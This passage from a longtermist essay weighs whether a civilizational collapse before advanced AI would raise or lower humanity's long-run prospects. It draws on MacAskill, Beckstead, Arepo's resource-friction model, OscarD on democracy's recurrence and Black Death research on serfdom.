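A second attempt could also end in permanent tyranny. One reply to MacAskill notes that if AI gives a small group the chance to seize power permanently, a rebuilt civilization has to get past that danger again, even if it is no more likely than before. But a collapse could also free people from a tyranny that AI had already made secure. The commenter thinks these effects could cancel out unless collapses are more likely in worlds that have avoided such tyranny. A regime with complete control might well be less likely to collapse, in which case the risk of a new tyranny would outweigh the chance of escaping an existing one.

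### What survivors might learn from the disaster

A disaster could also make people more careful. MacAskill lists this among the reasons p₂ might be lower than p₁. He suggests that survivors might build more cautious institutions or preserve an account of what went wrong. Any of our alignment research that survived could also help.

Beckstead concludes in the GiveWell post that the lessons people draw from a disaster are usually narrow. People often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for better defenses against pandemics, but he thinks it did much less to make anyone cautious about nuclear weapons. If he is right, neither a nuclear war nor a plague would make survivors much more careful with AI.

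Soeren Mindermann objected in the comments that the influenza was not a failure of global coordination, while many other global risks depend on coordination. He thought a disaster caused by governments failing to cooperate would be more likely to prepare people for other problems that require cooperation. Beckstead was not persuaded. He thought coordination failures had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, but he doubted those wars had made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

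Beckstead's answer seems more convincing if the collapse came from a nuclear war or a pandemic. A failed AI takeover is the exception, since even a narrow lesson from it would be about AI.

Proof that an earlier society had built advanced AI could also help, as one reply to MacAskill suggested. Our governments had no such proof while AI was a distant prospect. With it, a rebuilt society could argue about rules, train inspectors and negotiate with rivals long before it could build dangerous AI.

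This evidence is biased, though, because nobody can dig up the records of a civilization whose AI killed everyone. People rebuilding after a collapse would find the remains of a society that collapsed before it finished the AI transition, or of one that got through it. In the second case, they might conclude from its records that AI is safer than it is, without realizing that the earlier society had avoided disaster through luck, or through care that they weren't taking themselves.

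In the same reply, the commenter adds that if old records sped up economic growth, people might be richer around the time AI arrived and so have less reason to treat politics as zero-sum. But AI could also progress faster than it does now, and the commenter already finds the current pace frightening. The records could therefore raise or lower p₂.

Another reply is that people rebuilding their institutions could look at which of ours had worked and which had failed, and could design new ones without entrenched interests protecting the old ones. This could help with governing AI, because an international inspectorate would be much easier to set up before any company or government had a large AI industry to defend. But survivors couldn't choose their institutions freely if an army controlled the food.

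### Whether extra time would make AI safer

A collapse before the transition would delay AI, perhaps by centuries. Beckstead reports the view that this delay would give society time to mature. That view assumes the collapse would set industry back more than it would science and social progress.

His first answer is that early preparation is difficult. Decades before a technology exists, researchers don't know what safety work it will require or which parts of that work other people will fail to do. Both become clearer as the technology gets closer, so an extra century of work long before AI arrives might be less useful than an extra decade just before it does.

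Mindermann replied that the extra time might also improve the people and institutions responsible for AI. He cited Steven Pinker, who argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined over history. In the best case, a disaster might give society a few hundred more years of social progress like that of recent centuries, though he called this fairly optimistic. He added that someone who expects institutions to be inadequate when AI arrives might even see a disaster as the only way to a good outcome.

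Replying in the GiveWell comments, Beckstead accepted that institutions might have more time to improve. But he saw no clear reason to expect a disaster to slow technology more than it slowed social progress, since it could damage the causes of both. His best guess was that civilization would be reasonably well prepared if it stayed on its existing course, so a major change could increase the risk by more than it could reduce it.

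The disagreement is about whether institutions or technology would recover faster. Suppose that every century of social progress halves the risk from AI, and that our own risk is 10%. If institutions regain their present quality after 200 years and AI arrives after 300, the rebuilt civilization has an extra century of progress and a 5% risk. If institutions need 400 years and AI still arrives after 300, it comes a century before they have recovered, and the risk is 20%.

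Even a helpful delay would have to make AI substantially safer to offset the chance that technology never returns. With a 95% chance of recovery, a first-run risk of 10% and v at 1, a collapse before the transition leaves the long-run outlook unchanged only if p₂ is about 5%, so the extra time would have to nearly halve the risk from AI. If the rebuilt civilization spent just one more century than we did exposed to the roughly 7% risk from causes other than AI, the outlook would be worse even if its AI were perfectly safe.

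The result changes for people who are very pessimistic about AI. If p₁ is 50%, then with the same allowances for failed recovery and an extra century, the rebuilt civilization has better prospects than ours whenever p₂ is below about 43%. The arithmetic doesn't rule this out, so delay could help.

However, this arithmetic again leaves out the people who would die or suffer in the collapse. It also compares a collapse only with continuing to build AI as we do now. Governments could instead agree to slow AI down, which would gain time without destroying the institutions that would use it. That would be politically difficult, but a pessimist about AI should much prefer it to a disaster with unpredictable effects on the survivors. Beckstead makes a similar point about people who see the disruption of modern civilization as a benefit. It seems possible to correct many of its problems in ways far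 less harmful than allowing hundreds of millions of people to die.

### Scarcer fuels and ores

Delay can be dangerous even if it makes AI safer, because a slower civilization spends longer exposed to other risks, such as nuclear war.

Arepo has written several relevant models besides the one of repeated collapses discussed earlier. In one of these, the chances of moving between states, such as industrial society and the time of perils, depend on how many collapses have happened. For example, the first rebuilt civilization might have some coal while later ones have none. Arepo allows that rebuilt societies might also be more cautious, which could give an early one better odds than ours.

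Another version measures progress through the time of perils in years, so it can include smaller setbacks. Suppose the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, and an economic depression sets civilization back ten years. Those ten extra years at risk raise the chance of collapse by about two percentage points. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers it by about 0.4%.

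Arepo later used a much simpler formula to show how depleted resources could matter:

success = (1 − r)^(years × friction)

Here r is the chance each year that people use technology capable of destroying their civilization, and "years" is how long our civilization needs to get from the start of the time of perils to settling other stars. Friction is how many times longer a rebuilt civilization would take. Success means settling other stars without another collapse. A second collapse would multiply the time needed by the friction again.

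Arepo compares resources to apples on a very tall tree. Each civilization picks the lowest apples and then needs longer ladders to reach the rest. Fossil fuels are the clearest real example, because burning them uses them up. Modern farming also washes phosphorus from rich deposits into lakes and oceans, where Arepo thinks it is practically impossible to recover.

In Arepo's most striking case, the annual risk r is 0.1%, our passage through the time of perils takes 120 years, and a friction of 16 makes the rebuilt civilization's passage 16 times as long, or 1,920 years. Arepo dates our time of perils from 1945, so we have about 40 years left and a 96% chance of getting through. The rebuilt civilization has a 15% chance. The loss is (96 − 15) / 96, so one collapse is about as bad as 0.84 extinctions.

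This result depends heavily on the friction. The next table keeps the 120 years but uses lower friction values, and it adds Arepo's less optimistic rate of 0.3% a year.

| Friction | Length of the dangerous period | Cost of a collapse, in extinctions, if r is 0.1% | Cost if r is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 years | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 170 years | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 480 years | 0.36 | 0.73 |

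The loss from a collapse is above zero even with a friction of 1, because people would have to survive another 80 years to get back to where we are now. These figures also treat any second collapse as final. If people could always recover and the friction stayed at 1, they would eventually succeed and the loss would fall to zero. With r at 0.1% and a friction of 4, allowing further attempts reduces the loss only from 0.36 to about 0.32, because each attempt takes four times as long as the one before. With a friction of 16, allowing them hardly changes the loss, because a third attempt would take over 30,000 years.

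Arepo also has a much higher estimate of r, 1.6% a year, based on close calls with nuclear weapons. It combines John F. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a 1 in 3 chance of ending in nuclear war with Arepo's own guesses for two other close calls: one on a Soviet submarine, where one of three officers refused to approve a launch, and one in which Stanislav Petrov decided not to report a false alarm. Together these give a 35% chance of having avoided nuclear war since 1945, or a risk of about 1.3% a year, which Arepo rounds up to account for other near misses and other weapons. The guesses are very rough. Still, at a rate that high, any lengthening of the dangerous period would greatly reduce the rebuilt civilization's chance of getting through it. With a friction of just 1.4, that chance would be 6%.

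The formula also assumes that r stays the same however slowly a civilization develops. A society short of energy might build fewer nuclear weapons and take longer to invent new ones. If friction were 16 but the annual risk were 16 times lower, the rebuilt civilization would have the same 89% chance as one with no friction. One reader suggested that scarcity might force people to live more sustainably and so make collapse less likely, but also that old nuclear weapons might still be usable. Arepo treats r and friction as separate for simplicity, and acknowledges not knowing how they would interact.

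### Is a friction of 16 believable?

Arepo's values for friction are loosely based on how much energy various sources return for each unit people use to get it. A friction of 16 might describe a world that gets most of its energy from solar power with no gains in efficiency, or one where climate change or mineral shortages make expensive energy even harder to cope with. A friction of 1.4 might describe a world with plenty of nuclear power or useful wreckage. Arepo says that friction is extremely hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten, and that values above 16 could be reasonable.

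A large fall in energy returns doesn't necessarily slow an economy by the same factor. If an energy source returns 20 units for each unit used to produce them, 95% of its output is left for other uses. If it returns 5 units, 80% is left. A fourfold fall in the return therefore reduces the energy left for other uses by only about 16%. The effect becomes severe when returns get close to one, or when people can't afford to build the power stations.

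Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilizations might have it as easy as we did, or easier, because we have left so many refined materials on the surface. Their argument is strong for metals. Miners today often dig up ore that is less than 1% copper, while the copper wire in an abandoned building is almost pure.

Arepo expects the benefit to be small and temporary. Metal corrodes, and collecting scrap from hundreds of miles around could cost more than working a single mine. Recycling also loses some metal. If people melted it down once a decade and lost 5% each time, about half would be gone after 130 years.

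The speed of corrosion is less certain than this suggests. Arepo takes the figure of 500 years for much of our metal to disperse from Alan Weisman's book *The World Without Us*, but the passage describes aluminum dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans still lying among the trees after that long. Ordinary steel would corrode faster. Even so, a civilization that rebuilt within a few centuries would probably have a lot of usable metal, so ores alone seem unlikely to produce a friction of 16.

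Fuels are a bigger problem, since nobody can salvage coal that we have burned. MacAskill lowers his estimate of the chance of recovery from 95% or more to below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Taking the limits of those ranges, depletion doubles the chance of failing to recover, from 5% to 10%. In the loss formula, a collapse before the transition would destroy 10% of the future instead of 5%, assuming prospects are otherwise equal.

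That is a serious loss, but far smaller than 84%. In Arepo's model, with r at 0.1% a year, a friction of about 1.4 would reduce the rebuilt civilization's chance of success by roughly as much as the fall in MacAskill's estimate from 95% to 90%. The comparison is imperfect because MacAskill estimates whether technology returns, while Arepo mainly considers how long people then spend in danger. Survivors might nearly always regain our technology and still develop more slowly afterwards. But if scarcity made progress 16 times slower, it would be surprising for it to have so little effect on recovery. A friction between 1 and 4 seems easier to defend, although nobody has good evidence for any particular value.

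The kind of collapse and the time before recovery matter too. Arepo notes that a pandemic would leave behind resources that a nuclear war would destroy. A long gap before recovery would give forests time to grow back and carbon dioxide time to leave the atmosphere, but by then much of the scrap metal would have rusted away.

If p₂ includes dangers other than AI, even modest friction can raise it noticeably. Suppose our civilization needs one century to get through the time of perils and faces a 10% risk from AI, plus a 7% risk per century from everything else. Its total risk is about 16%. A rebuilt civilization that faced the same risks but needed three centuries would have a total risk of about 28%. Arepo concedes that depletion would hardly matter if AI arrived within a decade or so and then either killed everyone or solved every other problem. Depletion would likewise hardly matter for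 a rebuilt civilization that reached safe AI soon after regaining the ability to destroy itself, because the other risks would have little time to build up.

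## Whether values and institutions would be worse

A rebuilt civilization could regain our technology and survive the AI transition but still have a worse future than we would have had, because its people were crueler or less free. In the loss formula, v measures this difference, and the earlier figure of 0.8 was only an illustration.

People who expect v to be below 1 usually argue that we have been lucky. They think today's world is more democratic and liberal than it would be in most possible histories, so a rebuilt civilization would probably do worse.

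### The argument from luck

MacAskill makes this argument briefly in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks a catastrophe that killed billions could do lasting harm by destroying existing democracies, because the present level of democracy is "higher than we should expect given a reroll of history". He also expects the culture that followed to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and morally open-minded. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

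A few months later, when he discussed Sisyphus risk, he no longer felt that the case was very strong, though he is its best-known proponent. Other people had challenged him on it, and he saw obvious reasons why someone might be biased toward it. Yet he also suspected that a setback's effect on the quality of the future, which depends on this argument, was at least as large as its effect on existential risk.

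The argument is a case of regression to the mean, and a simple formula shows what it requires. Suppose each society's values and institutions have a score from 0 to 100, and the value of its future is proportional to that score. Then

expected score after recovery = average + continuity × (present − average)

The average is over many reruns of history, and the present is our own score. Continuity is the share of the difference between them that survives the collapse. It is 0 if the new civilization is a fresh draw and 1 if nothing changes.

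With an average of 50, a present of 80 and a continuity of 0.5, the expected score is 65, a fall of 19%, so v is about 0.81. If the chance of recovery is 95% and AI is equally dangerous in both attempts, a collapse before the AI transition destroys about 23% of the expected future instead of 5%. Multiplying this loss by Ord's 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war gives a budget entry of 1.1%, eleven times his own.

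Other inputs give very different results.

| Average | Present | Continuity | Expected score | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0.9 | 77 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.5 | 65 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 55 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 80 | Any | 80 | 1 |
| 80 | 60 | 0.5 | 70 | 1.17 |

A collapse makes values worse only if we are above average and lose some of that advantage. If we are below average, the expected score rises. Nobody can measure these inputs, so the table only shows what someone would have to believe to reach a given v.

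The value of the future might not be proportional to the score, either. MacAskill mentions a model he developed with Fin Moorhouse, in which that value is the product of how well people handle several independent challenges, such as how to treat digital minds. If there were five challenges and a rebuilt civilization did 5% worse on each, its future would be worth 23% less. A small general decline in wisdom could therefore cause a much larger loss of value. But if societies tend to reach the same moral conclusions once they have time to think, the score at the moment of recovery hardly matters.

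### Whether most other histories would be worse

MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a Reason article on his book, describes abolition as a moral revolution that religious dissenters started in the eighteenth century against a practice people had hardly questioned for ages. MacAskill draws on the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues in *Moral Capital* that the British campaign could easily never have happened. Many people had long disliked slavery without organizing against it, and Brown thinks the crisis of the American Revolution helped turn their unease into a movement.

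In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik compares a severe catastrophe to a roll of the dice on the conditions from which society develops. But he is more inclined to think slavery would have ended eventually, even if the South had won the American Civil War. He thinks the modern world would then plausibly have been similar to ours, though probably somewhat worse.

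Brown and Tomasik could both be right, since a movement that fails to appear in one century may succeed in another. But v depends on whether the movement succeeds before the AI transition. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, so if abolition had come about 140 years later, slavery would still be legal there today.

*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) gives a rough count of how often democracy has arisen. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. Democracy seemed to have started independently about four times: in ancient Greece, ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD, who had known only of Athens, concluded that democracy was rare, but less rare than expected. If there were more than a few dozen independent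 societies after a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

Taken at face value, the count supports this. Four in 74 is about 5%, and at that rate the chance of at least one democracy among 36 independent societies would be about 86%. But many of the 74 had contact with earlier civilizations, so they were not independent trials, and OscarD checked only the borderline cases by hand. One democracy among 36 societies would also be far from a democratic world.

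These examples show that history could have gone differently, but the argument from luck also requires most of the alternatives to be worse. The leader of a reading group on *The Precipice* reported that its members disagreed about this. Some thought our values were in perhaps the top tenth of what history could have produced, while others thought they were about average for reruns of history from 1000 BC. The second group expected survivors to end up with better values than ours, because they would start with much better ideas than people had in 1000 BC.

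The group's leader was fairly sympathetic to the idea that we have been lucky, since the Qing, Ottoman, Soviet or Nazi empires could have become more dominant in the last few centuries. Another commenter replied that empires with different moral foundations might have made economies more egalitarian, or tried to improve the whole world much earlier. The commenter also didn't think a world where people gave up meat on moral grounds would be worse than ours. The reply seems logically right, because listing terrible alternatives, such as a Nazi victory, doesn't show how good the average alternative would have been.

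Anyone who gives a lot of weight to animals has a particular reason to doubt that a rebuilt civilization's values and institutions would be worse than ours. In GiveWell's post, Beckstead mentions the treatment of animals among the reasons people give for thinking modern progress might be bad overall, though he disagrees with that view. But if the harm from industrial farming outweighs the gains in human freedom, our civilization could be worse overall than one with worse politics and fewer factory farms.

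Democracy is also less widespread now than the argument might imply. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74% of people live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies, which have effective checks on the executive and strong civil liberties as well as free elections. On its index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the level for the average citizen peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level. Most people before the twentieth century had even less say in how they were governed, so the present may still be unusually democratic, but a civilization could be much more democratic than ours.

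A rebuilt civilization should be compared with the society we would have had during the AI transition without a collapse, and the decline of democracy means that society may be less free than today's. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, home to 41% of the world's people. In 2015, when Beckstead listed the flowering of democracy among the great achievements of recent centuries, it was easier to assume that the trend would continue.

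The comparison also depends on which societies are included in the average. If it includes every past kingdom and empire, ours looks very good. But a rebuilt civilization on the verge of AI would be industrial and mostly literate, and ours is the only known civilization of that kind. OscarD acknowledges that democracy might have arisen with industry regardless of what came before. If so, medieval monarchies would be poor evidence about a rebuilt world.

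MacAskill has another reason to expect a decline if civilization collapses after the AI transition. He thinks a liberal world would then be more likely to collapse than an authoritarian one, so the societies that collapse will tend to be the better ones. Suppose half of all possible worlds are liberal and score 80, and the other half are under one authoritarian power and score 40, for an average of 60. If 10% of the liberal worlds and 5% of the authoritarian ones collapse, two-thirds of the collapsed worlds were liberal, and the collapsed worlds as a group averaged 67 beforehand. One reply to MacAskill extends this argument to collapse before the transition, since a world government could prevent many catastrophes. The extension adds little for a collapse next year, because we already know roughly what kind of world we live in.

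### The tendency to rate one's own society highly

Every society judges itself by its own values, so it usually rates itself highly. OscarD remarks that the Romans were probably pleased with their moral progress too. If people today give themselves 80 but a neutral judge would give them 65, using the neutral score raises v from 0.81 to 0.88, assuming an average of 50 and a continuity of 0.5.

OscarD still finds the direct case for moral progress strong enough to overcome this suspicion. His conclusion is easier to accept for some kinds of progress than for others. Enslaved people had good reasons to want freedom long before most free people agreed with them, so we can be confident that abolition was an improvement without relying much on modern taste. Individualism and secularism are harder to defend this way, because many people who live without them don't want them.

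OscarD also tentatively suggests that our interest in how often democracy arises is itself evidence that we were lucky, since people in a world without democracies would probably never ask. But those people could ask the same question about whatever they valued instead, and they too might conclude that they had been unusually lucky.

### How much would survivors inherit?

A collapse would leave behind books, and people who remembered living in a democracy. OscarD expects these memories to stay fairly strong if industry returns within tens or hundreds of years, though perhaps not if it takes thousands. Even if democracy disappeared at first, people in a country like Australia might want it back. They would also inherit moral conclusions, such as that slavery is wrong, without needing another abolitionist movement to reach them.

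The length of recovery therefore matters a lot. If each generation of 25 years loses a tenth of what remains of our advantage, then after a century continuity is 0.66 and v is 0.87, using the same average of 50 and present of 80. After five centuries, continuity is 0.12 and v is 0.67. Rodriguez's more optimistic range for a second industrial revolution is 100 to 3,700 years, over which continuity would fall from 0.66 to almost zero.

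Books also preserve ideas better than they preserve institutions. For many centuries, European scholars could read about Athenian democracy while living under kings. Survivors would have the texts of many constitutions, but a constitution restrains a government only if judges, soldiers and officials expect one another to obey it. The pessimists in the reading group went further and expected any real collapse to end most education and literacy. That prediction seems too strong for a disaster that leaves hundreds of millions of people alive, but it might be right for one that leaves a few million scattered farmers.

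In 2022 Will Aldred asked readers of an online forum to combine all of these considerations in one estimate. He asked them to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers completely, and to estimate how many would end up with worse, similar or better values, judged over the long run. One person answered 50 worse, 20 similar and 30 better. Another answered 69 worse, 30 similar and 1 better. The reading group's leader put the chance of better values at 55% and worse values at 45%, and left out "similar" because the outcomes would vary so much.

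These are the opinions of a few individuals, and they don't include estimates of how much worse or better the values would be. If "worse" means a future worth 30% less and "better" means one worth 10% more, the three answers imply a v of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.92, so even the optimist would expect a loss. If "better" meant 30% more, the optimist's v would be 1.03.

Tomasik offers some support for treating declines as larger, because he thinks the future could get worse by a wider margin than it could get better. He wants to reduce suffering, including the possible suffering of sentient software that advanced AI might run. People with other priorities, who think today's world falls far short of what is possible, may see more room for improvement than he does.

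### Where people would survive a nuclear war

A new civilization would not be a random draw from all possible histories, because the disaster would spare some societies and destroy others. Beckstead worried that a catastrophe might strike particularly important regions hardest, and that open societies might end up much weaker than authoritarian ones. A large nuclear war is the obvious example, since its main targets would include the United States and Europe.

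OscarD thinks the effect would be the opposite. China and Russia would be targets too, and the soot would do more harm in the Northern Hemisphere than the Southern. Countries would do best if they were far from the explosions, had coasts that kept them warmer and provided fish, and normally grew more food than they ate. Australia, New Zealand and southern South America meet all these conditions, and South Africa possibly does. Most of these places are unusually democratic.

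OscarD drew up this list by asking language models, which is weak evidence on its own, but the list agrees with what Ord said about New Zealand and southeastern Australia. OscarD also quotes a study of island refuges that identifies Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the nations most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. A nation that can feed its people may still be unable to keep a modern economy, and the smaller islands on the list could hardly rebuild industry alone.

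The democracy ratings mostly support OscarD. Australia ranks 12th in the world, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026). But Nord and colleagues find that Argentina, the largest country in southern South America, is becoming more autocratic. Their three highest-scoring countries, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, are all in a region where a nuclear winter would be severe. Nord and colleagues also no longer classify the United States as a liberal democracy, so its destruction would be a smaller loss to liberal democracy than when Beckstead wrote.

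Even so, people in the surviving democracies might be a small minority. OscarD imagines a war that cuts the world's population to less than a billion. If 800 million people survived, including everyone in Australia and New Zealand, those two countries would have about 4% of the survivors. Adding everyone in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay would raise the share to about 13%. But these countries would have working governments and industry, which much of the world would lack.

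The disaster would also favor some people over others within each country. OscarD thinks ruthless people might do better at first by looting, while communities that cooperate well might do better over several years, and leans toward cooperation winning overall. Preparation could make cooperation more likely. One commenter in a related discussion expects governments in a nuclear winter to ban food trade and fight over what is left, but thinks they might cooperate if they knew in advance that cooperation could feed everyone. If so, emergency foods would help preserve people's values as well as save lives.

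People who cooperate within a group can still be cruel to outsiders. Tomasik discusses Simon Knutsson's suggestion that any civilization able to settle space must have learned not to fight endlessly, and so might be more moral than ours. Tomasik replies that such a civilization could have stopped the fighting through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty among its members that didn't extend to outsiders.

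### Pandemics and falling birth rates

Distance from nuclear targets would not help in a pandemic. An engineered virus might spare isolated communities and people with rare genetic resistance. If resistance were spread evenly around the world, roughly three-quarters of the survivors would come from autocracies, about the same share as in today's population. Governments could also save their populations by closing their borders in time, whether or not they were democratic. New Zealand and North Korea both closed theirs early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

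A slow fall in birth rates would select for values much more directly. Fertility has been falling for centuries as societies have become richer, and the economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Insular Fertile Future* that a global elite culture that celebrates careers more than parenting spreads the decline. If a population of seven billion halved every two generations, humanity would die out in about 1,600 years. Hanson thinks it more likely that some groups will keep having many children and eventually replace everyone else.

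The groups that win must be insular as well as highly fertile, so that most of their young people stay. A group that raises six children per family but loses four of them to the surrounding culture only replaces its parents. Hanson thinks the winning groups will probably come from traditional religious cultures, since those are the main source of insular, fertile groups today.

His standard example is the Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, they grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to about 280,000 in 2013, even though a substantial share of them left. That is a doubling every 16 years. A commenter on Hanson's argument counted fewer than 3 million Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) in the world. If they doubled every 20 years, there would be about 100 million of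 them in a century, only 1% to 1.5% of humanity, but about 3 billion after two centuries.

That rate would be hard to keep up. Another reader of Hanson's points out that hundreds of millions of people can't all live in small farming communities with simple technology. As the groups ran out of land, their members would have to move to cities and meet the mainstream culture, and their birth rates might then fall like everyone else's.

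If Hanson is right, the new majority might not want much of what we value. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he describes groups like the Amish as rural, pacifist, egalitarian and fundamentalist. He expects them to resist attempts to slip them democracy, tolerance, diversity or self-expression, so he advises working out which parts of our knowledge they would honestly want and separating these from the rest. The blog post *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* is harsher, attributing their high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If so, it would be hard to remove the inequality without also lowering the birth rate that made the group successful.

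In the formula, this is a case of low continuity even though the books survive, because the people who inherited them would have spent generations learning to avoid what was in them. It is less clear whether their score would be below ours. A world of pacifists might be safer than one of armed democracies, but many of its women would have much less freedom.

Hanson's forecast also assumes that people don't develop AI able to replace human workers before populations fall. That assumption looks doubtful, because AI is improving quickly and these groups would need more than a century to become a majority, even at the Amish growth rate.

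### Whether freer societies would outgrow the rest

A small democratic minority could still shape the rebuilt world if it grew faster than its rivals. OscarD argues that how many communities become democratic matters less than whether the first to industrialize and spread are democratic. The main support for this is *Why Nations Fail*, a 2012 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They distinguish inclusive institutions, which give many people a part in government, from extractive ones, which let a small group exploit everyone else. They argue that inclusive institutions lead to lasting growth because they let many people innovate. Reason makes the related point that the great recent gains in health, wealth and morals came only after the rise of free speech, secure property, religious tolerance and the rule of law.

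Tomasik, who also discusses the book, cites China as a reason for caution, since it is technologically advanced and successful without being a democracy. He considers technology more inevitable than democracy because states that fall behind in technology risk losing wars.

Recent trends give the optimistic case little support. When Nord and colleagues weight countries by the size of their economies, the average level of democracy falls by more than 36% between 2000 and 2025, compared with a fall of 10% from the 2012 peak when every country counts equally. Democracies now hold a much smaller share of the world's economic power. But this doesn't cleanly test whether democracies grow faster, because part of the fall comes from large economies that became less democratic, and the United States accounts for the sharp drop in the latest year.

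A more serious problem comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's own theory. According to a summary in Tomasik's essay, they think extractive institutions can also produce growth while an economy is far behind the technological frontier. A society rebuilding after a collapse would be in that position, because it would be copying machines its ancestors had invented, and a dictator can order people to build power stations from old plans. Inclusive institutions would have their greatest advantage only once the rebuilt world had caught up with ours, which is about when it would face the AI transition.

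A growth advantage also takes a long time to overcome a poor start. Suppose the surviving democracies begin with a tenth of the output of the autocracies, and grow by 2% a year while the autocracies grow by 1.5%. After 200 years the democracies would have only about a quarter as much output, and they would catch up only after roughly 470. A stronger neighbor might conquer them well before that. If the democracies kept their factories and the autocracies lost theirs, the democracies could be ahead from the start, so where the bombs fell would matter more than the small difference in growth.

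Depleted resources might make a rebuilt world more democratic. Tomasik mentions the resource curse, the disputed idea that large reserves of oil and minerals encourage authoritarian rule. But some researchers think the causation runs the other way, because authoritarian governments extract resources faster, and some find that resources help democracy, so it would be unwise to count on this effect to offset the dangers of scarce fuel.

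### When temporary damage becomes permanent

Democracy and humane values might return after a collapse, but too late to prevent lasting harm. In a comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger repeated his concern that advanced AI could lock in worse values that would otherwise have been temporary. He also thought the world might become more susceptible to a global totalitarian government that nobody could remove.

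A longer wait for AI gives values more time to recover from a disaster, but it may also make a permanent global dictatorship more likely. The table is based on the assumptions that a disaster makes values 20% worse, that half of the remaining damage heals every 50 years, and that such a dictatorship has a 0.1% chance of forming in any year.

| Years from the disaster to advanced AI | Damage that AI makes permanent | Chance of a permanent dictatorship before then |
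|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 26% |

The fall from 17% to 0.3% illustrates why Denkenberger and his co-authors thought a full collapse might do less lasting harm to values than a disaster in which industry survived.

The figures in the dictatorship column are probably too high for long recoveries. In another discussion, a commenter told Denkenberger that a totalitarian world government would need advanced technology and a highly organized society, so it could hardly form until recovery was well under way. If only the last 50 of the 300 years were dangerous, the chance would fall from 26% to about 5%. Denkenberger answered that he had been thinking of a catastrophe that pushed the world toward totalitarianism without a collapse, and mentioned that some people think the Second World War could have ended that way.

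The same commenter doubted that AI would lock in values at all, because the idea seemed to come from older assumptions about how people would build AI and wouldn't apply to an AI made by copying a human brain. That may be a good reason to think an AI's own goals could change. But rulers could also make values permanent by using AI to enforce them, and an obedient AI of any design could do this. MacAskill thinks AI could make commitments binding indefinitely, and that whoever controls superintelligence might come to control the world.

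MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements, and negotiations on permanent ones started five years later. A society recovering from a catastrophe could likewise set its emergency government to expire unless renewed. An expiry date wouldn't restrain a ruler who controlled the army, but it could stop people in a democracy from making emergency rules permanent out of fear just before AI arrived.

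## What past disasters did to values and institutions

The values of v in the last section depend largely on guesses about continuity, the share of a society's advantage that survives a collapse. Nobody has seen an industrial civilization rebuilt, but historians know a fair amount about what followed plagues, wars and the fall of states. If disasters usually made societies crueler or less free, that would be a reason to expect v below 1 even without the argument from luck.

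The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, is the best-studied case. It killed about 40% of Europeans but left their fields, tools and buildings intact, so it comes close to showing how population loss alone affects a society.

### Serfdom after the Black Death

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reviews several decades of research on the plague. The plague left far fewer workers for the same amount of land, so wages rose and rents fell. In England real wages kept rising until the middle of the fifteenth century. The richest 10% held 65% to 70% of Europe's wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50% by 1450, although these figures come mostly from a few parts of Italy. Inequality grew again in the sixteenth century as populations recovered.

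The wage figures probably make the period look better than it was. The historian John Hatcher doubts that farm laborers could find 250 days of work a year at the high daily rates in the records. In Spain, wages rose but income per person fell, perhaps because too few people were left to support the old markets.

People's legal freedom changed more. Serfs owed their lord labor or fees and could not freely leave his land. About half of England's population lived under serfdom in 1300 and about 35% in 1400, but only a few thousand serfs remained by 1500. Landlords had tried to prevent this with laws that capped wages and punished workers who moved, but each landlord also wanted to hire workers who had left other estates. Mark Bailey, who studied 28 English manors, found serfdom in sharp decline from the 1350s onward. Peasants leaving for somewhere better mattered more than revolts or formal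 grants of freedom.

In eastern Europe, by contrast, lords imposed serfdom for the first time or made it stricter after 1500, and it lasted until the nineteenth century. Jedwab and colleagues describe a model by Wolitzky and Acemoglu that can explain both outcomes. When workers are scarce, a lord gains more by forcing them to stay, but the workers also gain more by escaping. Serfdom weakens if they have somewhere good to go. Western Europe had many towns that needed workers, while eastern Europe had fewer and weaker ones. The outcome also depended on how kings raised armies. Kings who could pay for an army out of taxes didn't need to give in to the nobility, while those who relied on nobles to fight for them often did.

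*Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence* (Bosshart and Dittmar, 2022) finds a similar split between eastern and western German cities. They had developed at similar rates before the plague, but afterwards building and manufacturing in the east fell by a third compared with earlier trends and with the west. Self-government spread in western cities but not in eastern ones, where lords were already more powerful.

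People often cite this as a case of one shock pushing institutions in opposite directions. A clean case of that would strongly support the argument about v, but the plague was also milder in much of the east, so the shock was not the same everywhere.

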